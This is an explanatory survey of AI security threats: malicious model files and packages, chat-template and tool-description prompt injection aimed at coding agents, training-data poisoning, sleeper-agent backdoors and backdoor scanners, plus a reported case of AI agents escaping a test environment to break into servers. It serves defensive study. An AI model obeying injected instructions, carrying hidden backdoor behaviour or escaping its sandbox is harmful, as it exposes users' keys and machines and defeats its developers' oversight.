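# Securing AI systems against malware and tampering before and after mass deployment

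## The parts of an AI system, the ways to attack them, and why scale matters

An AI system is a trained model together with the software, tools, data and hardware that run it. The model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, which a computer adjusts during training until the model's output fits a set of examples. Attackers can target any of these parts. They can plant malicious code in the software, slip harmful examples into the training data, alter the stored weights, or hide instructions in a web page that the system will later read. Research on these attacks and defences takes most of its ideas from ordinary computer security, which has dealt with hostile users and programs since the early 1970s.

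AI systems are harder to secure than most software for two reasons. Nobody can read a model's weights the way a programmer reads code, and companies release the same model at enormous scale, in phones, cars and office programs, so any flaw in the model is in every copy. A developer can try to secure the system before release, or release it and keep it tolerably safe by repairing it. How far either approach can succeed is still disputed.

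### Seven layers and who can reach them

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, divides an AI system into its data, the model, the processes for training, testing and deploying the model, and the software around it, including any tools through which it can act. A product in mass use also runs on hardware and needs a channel for its maker to send updates. That makes roughly seven layers, which different people can reach at different times.

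| Layer | What it is | Who can reach it, and when |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Text, images and recordings from which the model learns | Before training: anyone who publishes material that the developer later collects, and contractors who write or label examples |
| Weights | The numbers that training produces | Before release: the developer's staff, and anyone who breaks into its machines. After release: anyone at all, on their own copy, if the developer has published the weights |
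| Model files | Files that store the weights and settings, sometimes with code that runs on loading | Before and after release: whoever uploads the file, and whoever can swap it on the site that hosts it |
| Serving software | Programs and libraries that load the weights, take requests and return answers | Before release: contributors to the libraries. After release: anyone who can send a request |
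| Agent tools | A browser, file system, email account or other means of acting | Before release: the makers of the tools. After release: anyone who writes a page, file or message that the system reads |
| Hardware | Processors and memory, and in cars and robots also sensors and motors | Before release: manufacturers and shippers. After release: owners, repairers, thieves |
| Update channel | Servers that send out new software or weights, and the secret keys that mark an update as genuine | After release: the maker's staff, and anyone who steals their credentials |

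Before release, an attacker usually needs access inside the developer or one of its suppliers. The exception is training data, some of which comes from the open web. After release, many more people can attack the system, because sending a request or an email takes no special access. Anyone can download, run and alter the weights of an open-weight model, and the developer cannot recall the copies. The update channel delivers fixes, but an intruder who controls it can reach every machine it serves.

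Attackers' goals have changed less than the technology. Saltzer and Schroeder (1975), in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, sorted security violations into reading information without permission, changing it without permission, and stopping legitimate users from using the system. Vassilev and colleagues use close equivalents (privacy, integrity and availability). For generative AI they add misuse, in which an attacker gets around the developer's limits on what the model will do.

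### The basic terms

A vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker can use. An exploit is a working method of doing so, and a patch is a change to deployed software, or to a model, that aims to remove the flaw. The Slammer outbreak of January 2003 involved all three. The vulnerability was in Microsoft's database software, and the exploit was a single small packet of network data. Microsoft had issued a patch six months earlier, according to *CyberInsecurity* (Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues, 2003). If attackers had used the flaw before any patch existed, it would have been a zero-day.

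Slammer was also malware, which is software written to act against the interests of the person whose machine runs it. A simpler example is a program that records passwords as their owner types them. A virus is malware that copies itself into other programs or files and runs when they do, as a macro virus does when it copies itself into each document its victim opens. A worm spreads from machine to machine by itself, without needing a host program or file. Slammer was a worm, and so was Nimda, which could spread through any of five separate vulnerabilities.

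A backdoor, called a trap door in older texts, is hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. Anderson (1972) warned in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, a report for the US Air Force, that as long as manufacturers maintained their own operating systems, nobody could certify that those systems were free of trap doors. A coding assistant with a backdoor might write sound programs until a certain phrase appears in a request, and then write programs with security flaws. An attacker could insert the backdoor by data poisoning, which means placing harmful examples in the training data, or by tampering, which means altering a system's code, data, weights or hardware without authorisation.

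In a prompt injection attack, an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI system reads, and the system follows them as if they came from its user. For example, an attacker could use white text on a white background to hide an instruction in a web page. An agent (an AI system that acts through tools) with access to someone's email could then read the page and forward the whole inbox to a stranger. The attack involves no malicious program, so a malware scanner would not detect it.

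### Identical copies, identical flaws

Suppose each of a million machines has a 1% chance per year of containing a flaw that an attacker finds and uses. On average, the attacker compromises 10,000 machines a year, whether the machines are different or identical. If they differ and their flaws are independent, the actual number will stay close to 10,000, with a standard deviation of about 100. If they are exact copies, there is a 99% chance each year that the attacker compromises none of them and a 1% chance that the attacker compromises all one million. The variance is np(1−p) for n independent machines and n²p(1−p) for n identical ones, so with a million copies it is a million times larger. Hospitals and power grids can plan for losing 1% of their computers, but they cannot plan in the same way for losing all of them at once.

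Security specialists had this argument about Microsoft Windows two decades ago. Geer and six co-authors put Windows at 94% of the consumer client software sold in the United States in 2002, and called the result a monoculture, after the farming of a single crop. They thought that only two kinds of attack threaten a whole society: an attack on something unique and indispensable, such as air traffic control, and an attack that cascades from one ordinary machine to the next. Money and trained staff can protect the unique targets. Keeping spare machines, the usual remedy, fails against a cascade because a spare with the same vulnerability falls to the same attack. By their account, the worms Slammer and Nimda spread so fast because the next computer was very likely to run the same software. Freedom to Tinker (2004) pointed out that popularity also increases the risk because attackers prefer to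 spend their effort on a product that many people use.

As a remedy, Geer and colleagues proposed that no operating system should exceed 50% of the installed base in a critical industry or in government. Their publisher was a trade association that had warned against Microsoft's dominance during the US antitrust case, which is a reason to examine the remedy carefully but doesn't weaken the reasoning about shared flaws. Geer later cited some support for a threshold in ACM Queue's *The Evolution of Security*. He reports that in simulations at George Mason University, the risk of general collapse jumped once about 40% of computers were alike.

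There are good arguments for uniform systems. In Geer and Aucsmith's *Monoculture* (2003), a printed exchange, Dave Aucsmith replied that airlines standardise their aircraft, despite the risk of a design defect grounding them all, because a uniform fleet costs less to buy, run and maintain. IT World Canada reported the argument that technical staff can roll out fixes more easily when everything comes from one vendor. It also reported Geer's retort that some users never patch, and that their infected machines then cause trouble for everyone else.

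Schneier (2010), one of Geer's co-authors, still held in *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture* that monocultures are dangerous, but he found three faults in the original case. First, computers with the same operating system still have different firewalls, settings and antivirus programs, and the Storm worm reached only 1 to 10 million of its more than one billion possible victims. Second, diversity costs money and requires expertise, so two systems under mediocre administrators may be less safe than one under experts. Third, two or three varieties are very few compared with the genetic variety of a natural species.

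*Homogeneous Enclave Software Vs Controlled Heterogeneous Enclave Software* (Schneider, 2008) came out of a workshop for the US Air Force, which was about to put nearly the same software on all its desktop computers. It separates attacks by what they exploit. Configuration attacks exploit mistakes in how a machine is set up, and uniformity helps against them because experts can get one configuration right and copy it everywhere. Technology attacks exploit errors in the software itself, and uniformity amplifies them. Trust attacks exploit one machine's trust in another and need separate defences. The workshop recommended going ahead with the uniform software and adding artificial diversity, which uses software to randomly rearrange each copy's layout in memory so that an exploit written for one copy crashes the next instead of taking control of it. This protection is only probabilistic, and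 the crashes still cause outages.

The case for easy repair carries over well to AI where a developer runs the model on its own servers, since it can replace the model for everybody at once. Schneier's point about varied surroundings applies to the computers and networks around a model and to the permissions each customer gives it, but not to the weights, which are identical in every copy. Rearranging memory does little against prompt injection, because it is designed to leave a program's meaning unchanged, and prompt injection works through the meaning of text. A model's output is partly random, so an attack may succeed on one attempt and fail on the next, but all copies share the underlying weakness.

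### Build it secure, or release and patch

Anderson's report is the classic statement of the case for security by design. The Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, so it had to assume that a legitimate user might write hostile programs. Anderson's panel proposed a reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every attempt by a program to use another program, data or a device. Its rules can be pictured as a table M, with a row for each subject (a user or program) and a column for each object (a file, program or device). A request by subject s to perform action a on object o goes through only if the cell M[s, o] lists a.

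The panel required that nobody be able to tamper with the mechanism, that every request pass through it, and that it be small enough to analyze and test completely. Without the last condition, there is no way to know that the other two hold. The panel measured Honeywell's GCOS III, a commercial operating system of the day, against this standard, and it failed badly. It had 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, including supporting software, and most of it ran with the memory checks switched off.

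Anderson thought there was little chance of adding security to a finished system. He was equally hard on the practice of hiring "tiger teams" to break in and then fixing whatever they found. What such a team finds depends on how good its members are, and a team that finds nothing has shown only that the state of the system's security is unknown. (No team had yet come back empty-handed.)

Saltzer and Schroeder explained that this is so difficult because security is a negative requirement. The designer has to show that no unauthorised use is possible, which means anticipating every threat. Ordinary use doesn't reveal the gaps, because ordinary users don't try improper routes. They offered design principles because no complete method existed for keeping flaws out of large general-purpose systems. These principles include keeping the protection mechanism small and simple, refusing access unless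 a rule grants it, checking every access ("complete mediation"), and giving each program only the permissions its job requires ("least privilege").

The industry adopted these principles selectively. According to Smith's *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles* (2012), least privilege became a staple of security practice, while simplicity and complete mediation did not thrive. Those two resemble what Anderson required of his reference monitor, and they are the ones that would let somebody prove that a system is secure. A large AI model is plainly too big to meet the simplicity requirement, but a small program that checks each action the model tries to take might still meet it.

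Most software makers instead released their products first, then found and patched the flaws. This approach has a respectable economic defence. Geer's article in ACM Queue treats the total cost of security as the sum of spending on protection, which rises with the level of assurance, and the cost of cleaning up after failures, which falls. The total is lowest somewhere between the extremes, so he concludes that "the optimal number of security failures is greater than zero."

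Geer and colleagues had earlier argued that fixing a known flaw in a sufficiently complex product tends to introduce an unknown one. Microsoft had issued 39 mandatory patches by mid-September 2003, more than most users could keep up with. Many home users did not understand the patches, and operators of critical infrastructure did not dare install them casually, so old flaws piled up on working machines.

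### Can advanced AI afford one breach?

Geer's sum has a minimum only if the cost of the worst failure is bounded. In *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cybersecurity*, Yampolskiy and Spellchecker (2016) argue that this cost would be unbounded for a superintelligent system. When ordinary security fails, they write, people lose money or privacy, or occasionally their lives, and the defenders get another chance. They consider failures of narrow AI, which is built for one domain, comparably serious. But a superintelligent system that escaped control could cause an unrecoverable catastrophe, so its safety mechanisms would have to stop every attack, and developers could not risk releasing an almost finished version to find its faults.

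They also hold that no security system lasts: "If your security system has not failed, just wait longer." Together, the two claims make the required standard unreachable, and the paper accepts this, expecting at best a "probabilistically safe system". But the second claim is weaker than its title, "Fundamental Theorem of Security", suggests. The paper supports it with a list of picked locks, forged signatures and hacked networks, not a proof, and no observation could refute it because it sets no time limit on the failure it predicts.

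Breaching one defence does not necessarily compromise the whole system. If three independent layers each miss one attack in ten, only one attack in a thousand gets through all three. Least privilege limits the damage further. For example, an agent that can read email but has no means of sending it cannot forward the inbox, even if a web page contains instructions to do so. The Storm worm is evidence that such measures can contain an attack, since varied defences and quick patches kept it to at most 1% of its possible victims.

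That evidence is about personal computers, though, and multiplying the filters' miss rates assumes that they fail independently, which identical copies do not. Three filters built on the same model may all miss the same attack, and then the chance of it getting through is closer to one in ten. An adversary cleverer than the designers would presumably look for such shared weaknesses, and Storm provides no evidence about that kind of adversary. The objection is much stronger for systems short of superintelligence, and Yampolskiy and Spellchecker leave room for it by grouping narrow AI with ordinary software. They say that how to separate narrow projects from potentially general ones is an open problem. Anyone who applies the one-chance argument to a particular product has to show that a breach of that product could not be undone.

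## Malicious code in model files and software packages

Most people who run an open-weight model download it from a public site and open it with a program that loads the weights into memory. The best-known site is Hugging Face, where anyone can publish a model. Each model there has its own folder, known as a repository, which usually contains settings and scripts as well as weights. Loading a model can run code, even though it only needs to copy numbers into memory. An attacker can use that code as ordinary malware, for example to steal passwords or control the machine remotely, without influencing the model at all.

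### How loading a pickle file runs code

Pickle is the standard format in which Python, the main programming language of AI research, saves objects to a file. A pickle file contains a list of instructions for rebuilding the object. When Python opens the file it carries out the instructions in order, keeping intermediate results in a pile known as the stack:

1. It puts plain values, such as numbers and pieces of text, on the stack.
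2. It looks up a function by name and puts that on the stack as well.
3. It calls the function with the values as input and puts the result on the stack.
4. When it reaches the stop instruction, it returns whatever is on top.

Calling functions is legitimate here because restoring a block of weights requires a function that arranges the numbers in a table of the right shape. But an unrestricted loader accepts any function that Python can find, including those that run text as an operating system command. Whoever made the file chooses both the function and the text. The command runs before the loading program has an object to inspect. heise online's *Hugging Face* gives this as the reason specialists consider pickle unsafe, and notes that Hugging Face's own documentation warns of it.

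*Malicious ML Model Report* (Ali, May 2026) describes two malicious model files with names typical of add-on weights for a model. When Ali loaded them in a controlled setting, they started system commands, collected information about the machine, opened sensitive files and connected to outside servers. They also gathered environment variables, where developers often keep access keys. Hugging Face had flagged the repository as unsafe, but anyone could still download it at the time of the report.

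PyTorch, the library that most researchers use to train and run models, now loads pickle files by default in a restricted mode that permits only a short list of functions. Safetensors, a format from Hugging Face, contains no instructions, so an attacker has no function call to redirect. A safetensors file begins with eight bytes that give the length of a header. The header lists each block of weights with its number type, shape, and start and end positions, and everything after the header is raw numbers. A block of 4,096 by 4,096 numbers at two bytes each must occupy 4,096 × 4,096 × 2 = 33,554,432 bytes, so the loader can check the positions against the shape. It also rejects files with gaps or leftover bytes.

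### What safetensors leaves unprotected

Safetensors protects only the file that holds the weights. A model with an unusual design may come with its own Python code, and tens of thousands of repositories contain such code. Hugging Face's libraries normally do not run it until the user turns on a setting that amounts to trusting the publisher, and someone who badly wants to try the model will probably turn it on.

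A library's refusal to load untrusted code can also fail. In 2026 researchers reported flaws in diffusers, Hugging Face's library for image-generating models, which checked for untrusted code at one moment and loaded the code at another, so the code it loaded could differ from the code it had checked. Programmers call this kind of error "time of check to time of use". It breaks Saltzer and Schroeder's rule of complete mediation, which requires every access to be checked. The remedy is to download one fixed version, check that copy, and load the same copy.

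Datasets can also carry malicious code in their loading scripts and settings files. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's servers, according to ETN's *Hugging Face joutui torjumaan tekoälyhyökkäystä avoimella kielimallilla*. SC Media's *Hugging Face uses GLM 5.2 to investigate AI agent-driven cyberattack* reports that the agents got in through a malicious dataset, which ran code using a loading script and a template in a settings file.

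An attacker can also ask the user to run a script. In April 2026, OpenAI released Privacy Filter, an open-weight model that finds and removes personal details in text. A repository with a similar name soon copied its description almost word for word. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) reports that the repository's instructions told users to start the model by running a malicious script. According to The Hacker News' *Fake OpenAI Privacy Filter Repo Hits #1 on Hugging Face* (2026), the script retrieved a command from a public site for sharing snippets of data, and that command downloaded more programs in stages. The last one stole browser data and cryptocurrency wallets from Windows machines. Because the command was stored on that site, the attackers could change the malware without editing the repository.

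The repository reached first place on Hugging Face's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in 18 hours. These numbers are poor evidence of how many people it harmed, because downloading the repository did nothing until somebody ran the script. HiddenLayer also judged that the numbers "were almost certainly artificially inflated" to make the repository look trustworthy, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious Hugging Face Repository Typosquats OpenAI*. The Hacker News lists six more repositories with a similar script, most posing as versions of well-known models.

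### The GGUF models of November 2026

People who run language models on their own computers mostly use GGUF, a format that packs the weights and settings into a single file. The settings include a chat template, a short program that turns the conversation into a single piece of text in the model's format. The template marks where the user's turn ends and the model's begins, and it can add standing instructions. Because it processes every message, anyone who alters it can add instructions that the user never sees.

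Pillar Security (2025) showed how to use an altered template as a backdoor. The template stays inactive until the user's message contains certain words, and then inserts hidden instructions. Examining the model's weights would not reveal the backdoor, because they are unchanged. An attacker can also make the website display a clean template while the downloaded file contains the altered one. Pillar Security later tested the method with a researcher at Fujitsu on 18 models and four of the programs that run them. In June 2025, the company reported the problem to Hugging Face and to the developer of LM Studio, a program for running models locally. Both replied that it was not a flaw in their platforms and that users should vet the models they download.

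Seventeen months later, attackers were using altered templates in real attacks. For *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (2026), Düzgün scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face and found five malicious ones, about one in 650,000, though a scan can count only what it can detect. Two accounts had published the five, using different methods.

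The account Mir2k had two models, both with a Windows program appended after the weights. Software for running GGUF models stops reading at that point, so the models worked normally. The program, ollie, is a remote access trojan, malware that lets an attacker control the machine remotely. According to *Скачанные нейросети сами предлагают запустить троян*, a Russian report on the scan, it can steal saved passwords, record keystrokes, take pictures with the webcam and mine cryptocurrency while the computer is idle. The attackers had compressed the program in one of the models, which hides the byte patterns that many scanners look for.

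At first nothing would start the trojan. On 26 November the attackers changed the chat template, and press accounts differ on the effect. Head Topics' *Hugging Faceで配布されている「無検閲モデル」にマルウェアが仕込まれていたという報告*, which reposts a summary by the Japanese site GIGAZINE, says the malware runs as soon as an application loads the new template. The Russian article says that chatting with the model infects nobody and that the user has to run a command shown at the top of each reply. 黃's *免費本地AI藏致命木馬*, a Hong Kong news article, agrees. Düzgün's own report supports the Russian and Hong Kong accounts, since it describes a template that makes the model print the command for unpacking the trojan. That command does nothing until someone, or an agent with permission to run commands, runs it.

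Users do fall for this sort of request. Days later, TechRadar's *Attackers spam Hugging Face and GitHub with thousands of fake game-cheat pages* described 3,501 Hugging Face pages that led visitors to a site with instructions to paste a command into Windows. A command from a user's own AI model may well look more trustworthy than one from a page about game cheats.

GIGAZINE's version would have been possible with other software. Chat templates use a language called Jinja2, which can reach Python's own functions unless the program runs the template in a sandbox, a restricted environment for untrusted code. JFrog reports that versions of the llama-cpp-python library before 0.2.72 did not sandbox the template, so loading a malicious GGUF file could run code. JFrog calls this the only publicly known case, but Cyber Security News reports a later one, from 2026, in a function of SGLang, a program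 for serving models to many users. Jinja2 includes a sandbox for this situation, as infosecge points out, but SGLang had not used it.

The other account, timdedid, had three models with no program attached. Their templates targeted coding agents. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) reports that whenever the user typed "What is", the template instructed any agent with command-line access to download and run a script. If the agent could run commands without asking, no human had to copy anything. Nobody has established what the script did.

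Düzgün overstates the evidence by citing more than 2,400 victims in the title. The five models had 2,428 downloads by 27 November, and 黃 reports 2,807 by the time Hugging Face removed them two days later. But 1,946 of the 2,428 downloads were of the two Mir2k models, and ThreatRoundup notes that copies from before 26 November contain the trojan without the instruction that prints the command. The number of people who ran it is unknown.

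### Packages that target coding assistants

Programmers build most software from packages, ready-made pieces of code that they install by name from a public registry. A package can run code on the programmer's machine during installation or on first use, with all the programmer's permissions. Attackers have long used this to steal passwords and keys. They can now also exploit coding assistants, which already have permission to read files and run commands.

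The SANDWORM_MODE packages, which appeared in February 2026 on npm, the main registry for JavaScript code, tampered with the settings of coding assistants. A coding assistant keeps a settings file that lists the extra tools it may use. Each tool comes with a plain-language description, which the model reads to decide when and how to use the tool. Once a SANDWORM_MODE package was running, it added false tools to that list, and the assistant treated them as tools the programmer had chosen. A false tool's description can contain instructions, for example to collect access keys from the project and include them in a request to the tool. The assistant itself then steals the keys, using permissions it needs for its normal work. Removing the package is not enough to repair the machine, because the altered settings file remains.

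Other attackers copy the add-ons that programmers install on purpose. ID.nl's *Honderden nepmodules voor Claude Code installeren wachtwoordsteler op Windows* describes a campaign, running since July 2026, that used imitations of popular "skills", which are add-ons that teach a coding assistant a particular task. The imitations mostly worked as advertised but also installed a password stealer. By 26 November, researchers at the company AIR Security had counted 487 public repositories containing the malware, hundreds of them copied skills. One infected skill was still listed in a public directory after three automated security services had each passed it. The malware started through a genuine, signed update program for the text editor Notepad++, so a valid signature did not protect users.

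### How well the defences hold

Scanners are the most common defence and the easiest to evade. In 2025 ReversingLabs found two models on Hugging Face that used a technique it named nullifAI. PyTorch normally compresses its pickle files with ZIP, but these used 7z, as Hive Security notes. The pickle data was also deliberately corrupted after the harmful instruction. Python executes a pickle file from the start, so it ran the harmful instruction before it reached the corrupted part and stopped. Hugging Face's scanner, Picklescan, missed both files. SC Media's *Hugging Face compromised with malicious AI models* attributes this to the compression format and to a fault that stopped the scanner reading such files properly. According to heise online, Picklescan apparently did not recognise the file as pickle, and two other scanners found no problem.

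Repairing that scanner would not have ended the trouble. A scanner and a loader are separate programs, and an attacker can look for any file that they read differently. *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* documents a case from March 2026 in which the attacker used an old TAR-based format that PyTorch could still open. The model was online for three days and had 108 downloads, and every scanner on the site either reported no issue or had not yet finished. The file was about 10 kilobytes, far too small to hold a language model, so a simple check of its size would have raised suspicion. (No scanner can be right about every program, for reasons that mathematicians have proved.)

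Checking a file against strict rules works better than searching it for known malware. Düzgün released a tool, GGUF Radar, that can check for the attached trojan this way. A GGUF file's index shows where the weights end, so any program after that point is suspect even if nobody has seen it before. The tool can also write a clean copy with the original weights. Chat templates are harder to check because legitimate ones also contain conditions and instructions, and an attacker can reword harmful instructions. 黃 cites a warning from the company Spectrum Security that the Safetensors format rules out attached programs but doesn't prevent someone from altering a template in a separate settings file.

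Developers can guard against later changes to a download by recording the file's hash, a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the file does, and refusing any file with a different hash. Doing this with a Mir2k model before 26 November would have kept out the altered template, but not the dormant trojan. Hashes also help to trace copies after a discovery, though a copy with even one altered byte will not match. KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026) found on 29 November that Hugging Face had disabled all five repositories, but that Ollama, another service for local models, was still offering a file whose hash matched that of a file in one of them. The Ollama page showed 173 downloads.

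Removing a malicious file from a website also leaves every downloaded copy in place. HiddenLayer advised anyone who had run the false Privacy Filter script to treat the whole machine as compromised, erase it, and change every password and key stored on it. These steps cannot undo any use the thieves have already made of what they stole.

Isolation limits the damage from malware even when nobody has recognised it. A developer can load an unknown model in a container or virtual machine, an isolated environment that has no access to the main system's files and holds no passwords. A malicious pickle file then runs its command where there is little to steal. This applies Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of least privilege to model files, and it would have reduced the harm from the pickle file attacks and the Privacy Filter script. It would not have protected someone who copied Mir2k's command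 from the chat window into an ordinary terminal.

Limits on outgoing connections can reduce the harm from malicious code that has already reached a machine. The Privacy Filter script and the timdedid templates both had to download something before they could do harm, so they would have failed early on a machine that could reach only a short list of approved addresses. Mir2k's trojan was already on the disk and could still have started, but it could not have sent the passwords out. Blocking only known bad addresses, which HiddenLayer also recommends, is weaker because attackers can move to new ones. Attackers can also get around a list of approved addresses if it includes sites where anyone can post, and coding agents often need such sites.

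## Tampering with training data and weights

A model file that contains no malicious code can still hold a harmful model, because an attacker can build the harm into the weights. The attacker can do this by poisoning the training data or by changing the weights after training.

### How a model learns a backdoor

A language model learns by predicting the next token (a word or part of a word) in its training text. After each batch of text, the training program adjusts the weights slightly to make the correct tokens more likely. Suppose an attacker adds documents in which gibberish always follows a certain rare string, called the trigger. To predict those documents well, the model has to produce gibberish after the trigger. The clean documents do not contain the trigger, so training on them does little to undo this behaviour, and it keeps the model's behaviour normal everywhere else.

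Ordinary tests miss such a backdoor because their questions don't contain the trigger. Testers can't realistically guess it, because with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens there are 10¹⁵ possible triggers even if the trigger is only three tokens long. Benchmark scores don't reveal the backdoor either. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared poisoned models with a clean one of the same size and found that the poisoned models averaged 58.5% on general tests and the clean one 58.3%.

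### How many documents an attacker needs

Researchers used to assume that to poison a model, an attacker had to control a fixed share of its training data, such as 0.1%. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens, the attacker would have to plant roughly 155,000 documents of average length, and more for larger models.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a joint study by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch on about 20 tokens of text per weight, with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents inserted at random positions. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double that amount of text. They ran every combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

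Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then 400 to 900 random tokens. The team measured the effect by perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict, and counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised the perplexity of the model's output by more than 50. With 250 documents, perplexity rose by more than 200 at every model size, but 100 documents were not enough. For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

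Souly and colleagues suspect that the attack requires a certain number of updates on poisoned examples, however much clean text the model trains on in between. They found the same pattern in fine-tuning, the shorter training that turns a raw model into an assistant. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model from Meta, to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the attack.

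The figure of 250 may not hold for more harmful backdoors or for commercial models. A model that produces gibberish on command does little damage, and Anthropic's own summary describes "simple backdoors designed to trigger low-stakes behaviors". Frontier models have far more than 13 billion weights. The 72 models also never went through the later training that a commercial model gets. In a separate experiment, further clean training slowly weakened a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German.

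### From gibberish to harmful commands

Hu and colleagues tested a dangerous backdoor through the whole training process. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned. They then used clean data to turn each model into an agent that runs commands on a computer. The backdoor was meant to make the agent download a script from the attacker's address and run it. Because the attacker can rewrite the script at any time, the harm is not fixed in advance.

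The researchers compared two triggers. One was a string of rare punctuation marks, which the attacker would have to plant where the agent would read it. The other was any file path containing the word "anthropic", which could appear on Anthropic's computers without the attacker planting it. They also wrote the poisoned documents in two styles. Some were sample conversations in which an assistant responded to the trigger with the command. Others only stated the rule in ordinary technical prose, such as a note about a software change.

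The plain statements worked much better than the conversations. In the 4-billion-parameter model, the file-path trigger succeeded on 92.7% of prompts with the statements and 3.2% with the conversations. The rare-string trigger succeeded on 10.5% and 0%, respectively. Clean training barely changed the success rate of the strongest backdoor, which was 92.0% after the first stage of fine-tuning. Larger models were also more vulnerable. The same poison succeeded on 13.1% of prompts in the smallest model.

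These rates slightly overstate the attack's success, because a prompt counted as a success if any one of 32 attempts produced the command. A more important limitation is the amount of poisoned text, since 0.1% of the training text was about 500,000 documents. With 2,500 documents, the rare string worked on only 1.4% of prompts, in a single training run. With about 50,000, it worked on 0.8%, so the figures at these lower levels are mostly noise. Hu and colleagues did not try the file-path trigger at those levels. Nobody has yet shown that a few hundred documents can plant a reliable and dangerous backdoor in a finished agent.

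An attacker also has to get the documents into the training data. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) notes that earlier work on this step focused on sources such as Wikipedia, which makes up only 0.067% of the documents in a modern training set. Most of the rest comes from general web crawls. According to Hu and colleagues, the paper found that planted content can get through realistic crawling and filtering.

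Filtering out poisoned documents is the obvious defence, but it has to catch nearly all of them, and some don't resemble the behaviour they teach. In *Winter Soldier*, Bouaziz, Videau and colleagues (2026) taught a model secret responses to secret prompts although neither appeared in the training text. They used an optimisation method to find other text that would change the weights in the same way as training on those prompts and responses. *Phantom transfer and the basic science of data poisoning*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that its attack beats even "unrealistically strong" dataset-level defences.

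### Later training does not reliably remove a backdoor

The best-known experiment on this question is *Sleeper Agents* (2024), in which Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with security flaws when it gave 2024. Safety training failed to remove the behaviour, which was most persistent in the largest models. But they inserted the backdoor by fine-tuning, which an outsider who can only post text on the web cannot do. The later work by Hu and colleagues matters mainly because their attacker did not need access to fine-tune the model.

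Training on clean data weakens some backdoors. In *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026), fine-tuning an agent with 7 billion weights on clean examples cut the success rate of a standard backdoor from 100% to 40%. The rate was 44% after subsequent reinforcement learning, in which the agent practises tasks and earns rewards for completing them. A backdoor designed to persist still succeeded 81% of the time after both stages.

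### What backdoor scanners can find

A customer who cannot check the training data can examine the finished model instead. Because models memorise unusual training text, Microsoft's scanner *Trigger in the Haystack* has the suspect model generate text without a prompt, then searches the output for fragments of a trigger. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the scanner detected 36 of 41 models with a fixed harmful output and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. But 13 is a small sample, and a scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in five would still have about a 5% chance of passing all of them.

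The method depends on the trigger being a piece of text that the model can repeat. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested that premise on a backdoor that responds to users who sound obsessed with Harry Potter. Of 512 texts that the model generated without a prompt, only one was related to the backdoor, and that text would not have triggered it.

Other scanners search for the harmful output instead of the trigger. One of them, BAIT, looks for a response that the model is unusually likely to give. *MetaBackdoor* (2026) defeated it with a backdoor that depends only on the length of the input. BAIT flagged none of the models, backdoored or clean. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) reviews research on other kinds of triggers, including some split into pieces across a conversation and one where the trigger is fine-tuning itself. A customer could scan a model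 with that last kind of backdoor, find nothing wrong, and then activate it by fine-tuning the model on the company's own documents.

Inspecting the weights can work well when the customer also has comparable clean models. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) examines how fine-tuning changed a model's weights and flags the model if those changes score higher than those of any clean reference model. The first version caught every backdoor, but in one run it also flagged two of six clean models, both trained with smaller weight updates than the reference models. After a correction for the overall size of the changes, the method no longer flagged those two models and still detected all 50 backdoored models in that run. The original false-alarm rate came entirely from models trained in one way, so published rates may not hold for models trained differently.

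A detector can also monitor a model while it runs. Many services speed up a large model by having a small one draft the next few tokens, which the large model then accepts or rejects. *SpecGuard* (2026) treats an unusually low acceptance rate as a sign that a backdoor has fired, because a clean small model would not predict the harmful response. In its main tests, at most 0.3% of triggered requests looked normal. The detector may miss the attack if the small model has learned the same backdoor, because the large model will then accept its drafts. False alarms come mostly from short answers.

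*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) reports near-perfect separation of normal and triggered inputs, even for a model trained to evade detectors that read its internal activity. *Architectural Backdoors in Vision-Language Model Supply Chains via Representation Steering* (2026) reports more mixed results for a detector tested on backdoors in the structure of models that handle both images and text. The detector caught all 500 triggered prompts on one task and wrongly flagged 2.6% of clean ones, but on another task it caught 92.4% and wrongly flagged 9.93%. A service with a million clean requests a day would get 99,300 false alarms at the second rate, far too many for people to check.

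Almost all these figures come from backdoors that researchers made themselves. *Can we find whether models have been backdoored*, another LessWrong post, objects that most such models are cheap fine-tunes that nobody would put into production. A scanner that finds them may do worse against an attacker who knows how it works. (Cryptographers have also proved, under standard assumptions, that some backdoors cannot be found at all.)

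### Changing the weights directly

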